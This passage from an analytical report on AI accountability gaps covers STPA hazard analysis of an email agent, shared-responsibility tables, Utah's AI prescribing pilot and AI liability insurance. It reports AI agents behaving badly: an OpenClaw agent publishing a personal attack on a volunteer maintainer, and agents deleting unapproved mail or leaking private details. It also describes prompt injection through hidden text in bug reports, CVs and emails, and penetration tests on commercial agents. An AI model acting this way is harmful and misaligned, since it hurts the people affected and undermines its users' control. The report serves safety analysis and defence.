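Most writers treat these causes as obstacles that better rules or engineering could remove. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that some arrangements make accountability impossible unless the arrangements change. They derived nine conditions from a review of 15 papers and a reanalysis of 27 interviews they had conducted with technical, legal and social specialists. The last column of the table, which is not part of their work, matches these conditions to the seven cases.

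| Condition | Meaning | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Responsibility is spread over many people or companies | The MCP dispute |
| Sanction incapacity | The law can't punish the actor concerned | None |
| Regulatory gap | Rules are unclear, or practitioners don't know them | Deployers who think their duties belong to the vendor |
| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain the result or trace its cause | Yue's lost instruction |
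| Moral incapacity | The actor can't understand blame | None |
| Temporal rationalisation | Oversight is too slow, or decays over time | The sepsis model in April 2020 |
| Accountability displacement | Blame moves to users, operators or the machine | Uber's operator |
| Ideological rationalisation | People present AI as inevitable or beyond control | None clearly |
| Economic-driven prioritisation | Speed or profit comes first | Uber's single-operator cars |

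Two of the three missing conditions concern how difficult it is to punish a machine. In every case the law could reach a person or a company, so accountability was difficult but seldom impossible in Nguyen and colleagues' sense.

Nguyen and colleagues turned their framework into 20 questions and applied these to OpenClaw, using an incident unrelated to Yue's. An OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used programming library, after he rejected its proposed change to the code. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent. The researchers found 17 of their 20 conditions. This high score is less striking because several of the questions, such as whether the system can learn from punishment, would get the same answer for any AI system, and because the researchers acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous one.

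The framework mainly addresses whether anyone can answer for a harm, which is closer to the philosophers' culpability gap than to the neglect of a known hazard. But some of its detail applies to both. The researchers counted the passages in the papers and interviews that supported each theme, and found 48 for responsibility spread within an organisation and 48 for responsibility spread between organisations. They caution that the counts don't measure how common a problem is. Still, their material gives no reason to think the boundaries between organisations matter more than those inside them.

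### Whether experts agree about who should act

If disciplines were leaving hazards to one another, one might expect experts to disagree about who is responsible. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how responsible seven types of actor were for each of 24 risks. The study ran over three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own.

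Experts gave developers of general-purpose AI median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and rated governments, regulators and standards bodies about as high. They gave members of the public affected by AI only 2 or 3 for most risks, although they considered this group and AI users the most vulnerable. For most risks, the ratings of developers' responsibility met the researchers' test for consensus, which required at least 90% of answers to lie within one point of the median and more than 60% to fall exactly on it.

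This agreement suggests that the experts are not confused about who should act, but it is limited evidence because few of them worked for the organisations to which they assigned most of the responsibility. Of the 227 participants with a recorded type of employer, nine worked for a frontier AI company and 12 for a government. Participants also rated organisations rather than disciplines. "AI developer" covers the safety researchers, security engineers and interface designers within a company, who could disagree completely about which of them should act without affecting the result.

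A second limitation matters more for responsibility gaps. Saeri and colleagues asked for a single rating of responsibility, which they defined as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence. An actor who should act but can't might therefore get the same score as one who could act but has no duty to. The researchers acknowledge this, and warn that responsibility shared among many actors can become an "accountability sink", in which nobody holds it, and that competition gives the most responsible developers reasons not to act.

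Security specialists treat prompt injection as part of their field. OWASP, a non-profit known for its rankings of software weaknesses, put it first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. Specialists have also proposed remedies, but they can't redesign products that belong to others, and the remedies depend on developers building the safeguards and users keeping them switched on.

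### Disciplines, companies or incentives

The possible explanations for these gaps predict different things. If the gaps lie between disciplines, a company that employs all the relevant specialists should still have them. If they lie between companies, they should disappear when one company controls the whole product. If incentives cause them, they should persist even where one party has an undisputed duty to address the hazard and the means to do so.

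Invented citations fit the last prediction best, at least for lawyers. The MCP dispute mostly divided software companies whose engineers had similar training. Specialists from different fields worked together well on the sepsis model, and the harder problem was between the hospitals and their supplier.

The chatbot and the test car are the best evidence for a gap between disciplines, since each hazard arose largely inside one company. But both have other plausible explanations. Uber had no safety department that might have connected its operators' training with its software, and OpenAI's specialists may have had too little time. Yue's accident fits none of the three explanations well, because she was the deployer, the user and the only supervisor.

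The six cases therefore suggest that the remedy often requires knowledge from several disciplines, and that often nobody has the job of combining it. They support this better than the general claim that each discipline leaves the hazard to another, which is too strong. Even the weaker claim is uncertain, because all six incidents became public after something had gone wrong or a researcher had shown that it could. When a security engineer and an interface designer fix a problem together before release, they usually leave no court filing or accident report.

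### A check against other incidents

Hoffmann's report is a useful check because it draws on many more incidents and wasn't written to test this thesis. She derived six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 reports in the AI Incident Database. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse by users, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are failures of the AI, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which occurs when a system works as intended but does damage where it is installed. In Chicago, for example, a gunshot detector sent police officers to so many alerts that they responded more slowly to emergency calls.

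Hoffmann then classified a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, more than any other mechanism. That favours the ML researchers' view that preventing many harms requires a more reliable model. But AI failure was not among the recorded causes of the other 111, so many of those harms would probably still occur if better models were the only change.

Some incidents combined several mechanisms. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to catch people who sat English tests on behalf of immigrants to the UK. The software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious, which should have alerted people that something was wrong. ETS declared a result invalid only if two members of staff agreed, but they agreed for more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled visas on that basis. In Arkansas, an algorithm miscalculated the hours of home care for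 more than 19% of the people in a disability programme. Neither the state agency nor the software's supplier found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code.

These examples support the weaker claim that a remedy from one field is often not enough. They can't show that one field expected another to act, because Hoffmann's categories describe how harm happened, not who knew about the hazard beforehand. The database also relies on news reports, which over-represent dramatic events.

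The public doesn't have enough evidence to place a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, early in the 2026 war, in even these broad categories. US forces in the war were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. These would be different failures, respectively in maintaining the data, in the chain of command and in how people used the system's output. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Hoffmann places military targeting systems under harm by design, but adds that they can also fail and cause unintended harm. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November.

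## What closing the gaps would require

The remedy for each gap depends on its cause. Somebody has to examine the whole system if a hazard arises from a combination of parts, or change who bears the loss if prevention doesn't pay. Safety engineers, cloud companies, accident investigators and insurers already have methods for such problems. Most of these methods are older than language models, and some apply to AI better than others.

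### Hazard analysis of a whole system

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a matter of control. Traditional hazard analysis divides a system into components, estimates how often each one fails and combines the results. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that this method misses accidents in which nothing fails. In one example, a local rental company in Washington State had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Car ferries move cars with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars on board, and they blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived.

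STPA examines who or what controls each part of a system. A controller sends commands, receives feedback and relies on a "process model", its picture of the current state of what it controls. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer turns off the thrusters in mid-air because its process model is wrong. According to the handbook, the Mars Polar Lander was lost this way when unfolding its legs set off the sensors that detect the ground, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres up. An email agent fails similarly if it deletes messages after a summary has dropped its user's rule, because its record of what it may do no longer matches what the user told it.

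Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a controller, human or machine, needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a way to observe it and a model of how it behaves. These four conditions are a useful test of whether somebody with a duty also has the means to carry it out. Yue could watch her emails disappear, but she couldn't use her phone to stop the agent and hadn't expected compaction to remove her rule. The recruiter in the hiring example can reject a CV but can't see the white text in it.

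### An email agent, step by step

Suppose an employer gives its staff an agent that clears out old mail and answers routine messages. *RL-STPA* (2026) divides the method into five steps, beginning with identifying the losses to prevent. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does this by listing everyone the system affects, writing down what each person values, and restating each value as a loss. An employee values her records, so one loss is permanent deletion of mail she needs. Her correspondents value privacy, so another is disclosure of their private information to an outsider. The employer could lose money to a false invoice.

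A hazard is a system state that would lead to a loss under bad enough conditions. An example is the agent deleting mail without the employee's approval. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that inverting a hazard gives a constraint, which here is that the agent must not delete any message she hasn't approved for deletion.

The second step is to draw the control structure, which for this agent has four levels.

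| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The agent's software | Design, default settings, updates | Logs, incident reports |
| Employer's administrator | The agent's account | Grants and removes permissions | Permission records, alerts |
| Employee | The agent's task | Sets rules, approves a list, stops the agent | Proposed list, progress display |
| Agent | The mailbox | Reads, archives, deletes, sends | Results from the mail service |

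The third step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways, and the next table applies them to two of the commands.

| What goes wrong | The agent's "delete" | The employee's "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | A fraudulent invoice stays in the mailbox after she approved its deletion | She sees no sign of trouble and doesn't press it |
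| Given when unsafe | The agent deletes mail that nobody approved | She halts the agent halfway through moving a folder |
| Too early or too late | The agent deletes the list while she is still correcting it | She presses it after the mail has gone |
| Ends too soon or lasts too long | The agent continues past the end of the list | The agent resumes when the program restarts |

The fourth step is to look for what could cause the agent to delete mail that nobody approved. Compaction might have removed the rule, or a stranger's email might contain an injected instruction. The employee might have written "looks good" about something else, or approved a list that the agent later changed. An ML researcher would probably think of compaction, a security engineer of injection, and an interface designer of the misunderstood approvals. The method's main benefit is that it lists all these causes together.

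The last step is to derive requirements. Giving each one an owner and a test makes it harder for people to leave the work to somebody else.

| Requirement | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The mail service refuses to delete any message that isn't on an approved list | Provider's security lead | Order a deletion without approval |
| Rules about approval survive compaction word for word | Provider's ML lead | Force a compaction in several hundred sessions |
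| A stop button on the phone ends the process within two seconds | Provider's interface lead | Press it during a harmless task |
| Staff confirm new bank details by ringing a number already on file | Employer's finance director | Send a fake invoice |
| Nobody widens the agent's permissions without repeating these tests | Employer's administrator | Inspect the permission records |

The first requirement works outside the model, so it would protect the mailbox even if the rule disappeared. The phone call is probably the cheapest defence against invoice fraud, but a team that examined only the agent might never have considered it, because it isn't an AI safeguard.

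Doshi and colleagues also turn requirements into rules that software enforces on every tool call. In their example, a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and discloses details of the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues. No attacker is involved, and every tool works as intended. Their rules block some data flows, require others, allow the safe ones and require the user's confirmation for the rest. Users therefore have to confirm only when a real loss is possible, which should reduce the fatigue of constant confirmation.

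A program checked the rules on a mathematical model of the agent by searching every sequence of steps up to a set length. It found leaks without the rules. With the rules in place, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. A real agent also needs accurate labels for private data and for tools that can send data out, but an untrustworthy tool could carry false labels.

### Evidence for STPA, and a critique of borrowed methods

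Much of the evidence for STPA comes from its supporters. Leveson and Thomas write in their STPA handbook that in every comparison the method found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They wrote the handbook to promote STPA's use, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explores what the method can and can't do by applying it to an AI agent working inside an AI company. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied it to AI systems and found possible sources of harm in both their development and operation. None of this work compares the harm done by AI systems that were analysed with STPA with that done by similar systems that weren't.

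STPA is also labour-intensive, which a small company may struggle to afford. A language model could do some of the work, though *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) warns that such a tool brings its own hazards. The tool might email a report before anyone has resolved the errors in it, or attribute two parts of an analysis to different versions of the model without telling anyone.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Khlaaf criticises AI researchers for borrowing safety and security methods without the assumptions behind them. Failure modes and effects analysis, for example, comes from hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often. Software faults are systematic, so the same conditions produce the same fault until somebody changes the design. In security, "red teaming" means staging an attack to see whether an organisation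 detects it and responds. AI developers often use the term for prompting a model to see whether it produces something harmful. That is worth doing, but it doesn't show that anyone would notice a real attack.

Khlaaf thinks methods such as STPA are necessary for hazards that arise from interactions, but her criticism also suggests a limit to the worked example. The tables work only if an analyst can list the agent's commands, which is impossible for an agent that writes and runs its own programs. Her remedy is to define an "operational design domain", a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is designed to work. Doshi and colleagues likewise restrict their method to agents with a specific task. Both proposals reduce the hazard partly by giving up some of the flexibility that makes general agents attractive.

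### Shared-responsibility tables

A company that rents computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft can look up who is responsible for which security tasks. The provider is usually responsible for security "of" the cloud, such as buildings and machines, and the customer for security "in" the cloud, such as its data and settings. *Mapping of the system of software-related emissions and shared responsibilities* (2025) finds that the three companies divide these tasks in broadly the same way, and that Amazon has applied the same formula to sustainability. The customer's tasks depend on the service. A customer that rents a bare machine has to update the operating system, but one that rents a finished application doesn't.

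Such tables address gaps between companies, where each expects the other to act. For AI, *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) recommends naming who is responsible for each of nine tasks, from model design and deployment approval to incident response and redress for users. It warns that involving many parties can create an "accountability vacuum".

There are good reasons to assign some rows to the deployer. One anonymous expert in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues argued that the deployer chooses the supplier, negotiates whether the supplier may keep the data or train on it, and is the only party with a direct relationship to users. This argument works for privacy settings but not for prompt injection, because the deployer can't change the model. A deployer also needs information from its supplier, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the amended EU AI Act only partly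 meets this need.

Cloud computing shows what happens when a table assigns people a task they often get wrong. Amazon's file storage is private unless the customer opens it, but customers, whom the table made responsible for the settings, repeatedly exposed confidential files by choosing the wrong ones. In April 2023 Amazon began blocking public access by default on all new storage. Customers could already have done this themselves, but the new default helped those who had never read the table.

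AI developers have made similar assumptions about their users. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two security tests that IBM researchers carried out on commercial agents in 2025. One agent proposed software fixes when a developer tagged a bug report. Its makers held that a user who added the tag was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But an attacker could hide instructions in the report that the agent would read and the user wouldn't see.

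The other product let users build their own agents, and its makers imposed few restrictions because they expected users to add safeguards before putting an agent to work. The testers got into the provider's servers, which still held data from earlier sessions. Another customer's data could therefore have leaked, whatever safeguards that customer had added to its agent. Eykholt and colleagues also found that the first team had relied on its company's existing cloud security, which other engineers had designed for ordinary applications. These are only two products, but they show that a gap can open inside a company as well as between a company and its users.

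In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) offer a way to check such a division of duties before anything goes wrong. They draw a diagram of people, tasks and resources, then look for duties that are unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. They tried this on the Tempe crash and on a system that predicts complications of diabetes.

Giving two people the same duty can provide less protection than giving it to one, because each may rely on the other. Suppose one reviewer catches 80% of a system's errors. Two who work just as hard and miss errors independently would together catch 1 − 0.2² = 96%. If each relaxes and catches only half, they would together catch 1 − 0.5² = 75%, which is less than the one reviewer would catch alone. Several people can share the work, but the table should name one person who is accountable for it.

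### A named owner and a safety case

Even with a complete table, a company still has to choose who decides whether the whole system is safe enough to use. It can give this decision to one named person with the power to stop the deployment. That would address gaps between departments, such as the one between Uber's driver training and its software. Michigan Medicine's AI committee had the power to stop the sepsis model and did so in April 2020.

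The owner needs a basis for the decision. In aviation, medicine and defence, this is often a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the email agent, the main claim might be that it can safely delete approved messages from English-language mailboxes of up to 50,000 emails. Supporting claims would cover injection, compaction and the stop button, each with its own evidence. If the agent went through 300 forced compactions without an unapproved deletion, the rule of thumb from Yue's case would put the failure rate below about 3/300, or 1%, under those conditions. The safety case would not cover a larger mailbox or a new model, so the owner would have to test again or switch the agent off.

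A safety case depends on a complete list of hazards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* suggests that an AI company could use STPA to inform a safety case or to check what it covers. Ryan and colleagues write that engineers agree little on good practice for machine-learning components, and Khlaaf writes that developers struggle to say how much risk is tolerable when they can't predict how a model will fail. An owner could easily produce a well-organised safety case that justifies a decision already made. Independent reviewers can make this less likely, but they cost money, and Thompson pointed out that the people who know most are usually insiders.

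A single owner can keep the benefits of specialisation by leaving the specialists' work to them. Security engineers know more about attackers than a general manager does, and a manager who overruled them on encryption would probably make things worse. The owner can instead ask each specialist what they assume about everybody else, and check whether it is true. If the security team assumes that employees read every summary closely, the owner can ask the design team whether employees do.

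The owner also risks becoming what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone" and Ryan and colleagues call a "liability sink". This could easily happen to a junior safety manager with no budget. The owner therefore has to be senior enough to delay a launch, and preferably should not report to the head of sales. Large companies can afford this. A hospital with 500 admissions a year would probably have to share an owner with others.

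### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah began testing an AI system with human oversight specified in advance. Nolla Health's AI can prescribe creams and other topical acne treatments to adults without an office visit. It has to choose from approved treatments and can't handle severe cases. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how physician review loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a sample every week.

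The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter first stage and longer intervals between later reviews. At first, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. The company can apply to move on after hundreds of cases if physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and it has missed no "hard stop", a case it should have refused or passed to a person. Reviews then become weekly and eventually monthly, covering at least 10% of prescriptions. The difference matters because oversight specified in advance is useful only if everyone has the same specification. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to follow the attached safety protocol.

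Better models may make human checks unnecessary for some hazards. A model that never lost an instruction, for example, wouldn't need a reminder after compaction. Utah's approach sensibly allows for this by giving a company lighter review once it meets the benchmarks, and not before. The evidence applies only to the version that physicians reviewed, so a substantial change to the model should send it back to an earlier stage. Better models also don't remove hazards like the one on the ferries, where everything worked as its makers intended.

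The agreement rate is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Suppose the AI makes a mistake in a share e of cases, and a physician examines a share r of them carefully and approves the rest without much thought. If careful examination catches every mistake, then

observed agreement = 1 − e × r

An AI that is wrong 10% of the time would reach 95% agreement if the physician examined only half its prescriptions carefully and approved the rest. Dobbe cites the concern that human oversight can become a "rubber stamp", which here would make the AI look better. Nolla Health's report that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases has the same weakness. Utah could address this by planting known errors among the prescriptions and counting how many the physicians catch. It could also have physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

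Reviews of a few hundred patients also can't rule out rare harm. If one prescription in 1,000 caused a serious reaction, the chance of seeing at least one among the first 600 patients would be

1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

The later samples can also miss rare faults. A 10% sample has an 88% chance of including at least one case of a fault that affects 20 patients, but only a 10% chance of including a fault that affects a single patient. This is probably acceptable for acne creams because a wrong choice seldom does lasting damage. Utah's restriction to low-risk treatments may protect patients more than the reviews do.

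Some of Utah's doctors have objected to this approach. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the medical licensing board asked the state to suspend an earlier pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), pointing out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the state could cancel the pilot. This was a fair answer about the first phase but did less to settle doubts about the later ones. The state has since tightened the test for leaving the first phase, requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines instead of 250 in total. The board also has a working group that discusses proposals with the state's AI office.

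Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. The pilot runs until October 2027, so it can't yet show whether this kind of oversight works.

### Incident reporting and investigation

Gaps also arise because each user sees too few failures to recognise a pattern, and incident reports address this. Utah requires pilot companies to report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. The company must also stop issuing prescriptions autonomously and return to full physician review. This is stricter than most reporting rules because it makes the system safer before the investigation is finished.

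Other schemes cover particular products or very serious events. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The EU's reporting duty for high-risk hiring systems starts in December 2027. The AI Incident Database accepts a much wider range of cases but can't compel reports. None of these schemes would have required a report on Yue's emails, although an agent that ignores its user's approval rule in a company's accounts department could do far more damage.

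A broader scheme would have to include near misses, which are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. People report these more readily if they don't expect punishment. Ryan and colleagues recommend a "just culture", in which organisations encourage people to report problems without fear of blame. But a company's reports could be used against it in court. US law partly avoids this problem by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages. Lawmakers could give the same protection to the conclusions of people who investigate AI incidents, while leaving injured people free to use the underlying records.

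Investigators would need those records to still exist. For an email agent, they would include the model version, the standing instructions, every tool call and every compaction summary. Keeping all this for millions of users would be expensive and would create a new store of private information, so a provider might keep full records for a few weeks and hold them longer only after an incident. Investigators would also need access to specialists from several fields, as the NTSB had in Tempe. A national body could afford such investigations for deaths and widespread failures, but not for every deleted mailbox.

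### Liability and insurance

The remaining proposal is aimed at incentives. As before, let c be the cost of a safeguard, b the loss it would save the company and B the loss it would save everyone. If q is the share of other people's losses that the company expects to pay, the safeguard pays for itself when

c < b + q × (B − b)

In the earlier example of a confirmation step, c was $2 million, b was $1 million and B was $10 million. The company would add the step if q were more than 1/9, or about 11%. Even imperfect liability can therefore change a company's decision. But q can easily be below 11% when victims don't know what happened to them, can't prove it or have suffered too little to justify a lawsuit.

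The EU's revised Product Liability Directive raises q for some injuries. *The Conscience Fallacy* approves of rules that follow an action along the chain from provider to deployer, but objects that they stop at the model and don't trace its judgement back to the many people who shaped it. Tracing it that far would be difficult in a lawsuit and perhaps unnecessary, because a provider that has to pay has a reason to find out which of its suppliers or departments caused the problem.

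Providers can use contracts to pass the risk to users. Utah's agreement prohibits Nolla Health from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. A similar rule for email agents would prevent a provider from avoiding liability by telling users to check everything. It would also raise prices and could drive out small or free projects such as OpenClaw.

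Liability is worth little if the company can't pay. Utah therefore requires its clinical pilots to carry insurance that explicitly covers risks from the AI, or to insure themselves. An outside insurer can also improve safety before anyone is hurt, by charging less to a company that has a working stop button or refusing to cover one that doesn't. Self-insurance provides no such check. But an outside insurer needs incident reports to learn which safeguards reduce claims. Without them, it may charge careful and careless companies the same.

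AI also makes losses harder to spread. If 1,000 insured companies each had an independent 1% chance of a claim in a year, the insurer would expect about 10 claims and would rarely see more than 20. If they all used the same model and a bad update to it caused the claims, there could instead be a 1% chance of 1,000 claims at once. The average is the same, but a year with 1,000 claims could bankrupt the insurer. To set a sensible limit on its cover, the insurer would need to know which customers depend on the same model, and many of those customers may not know which model they depend on.
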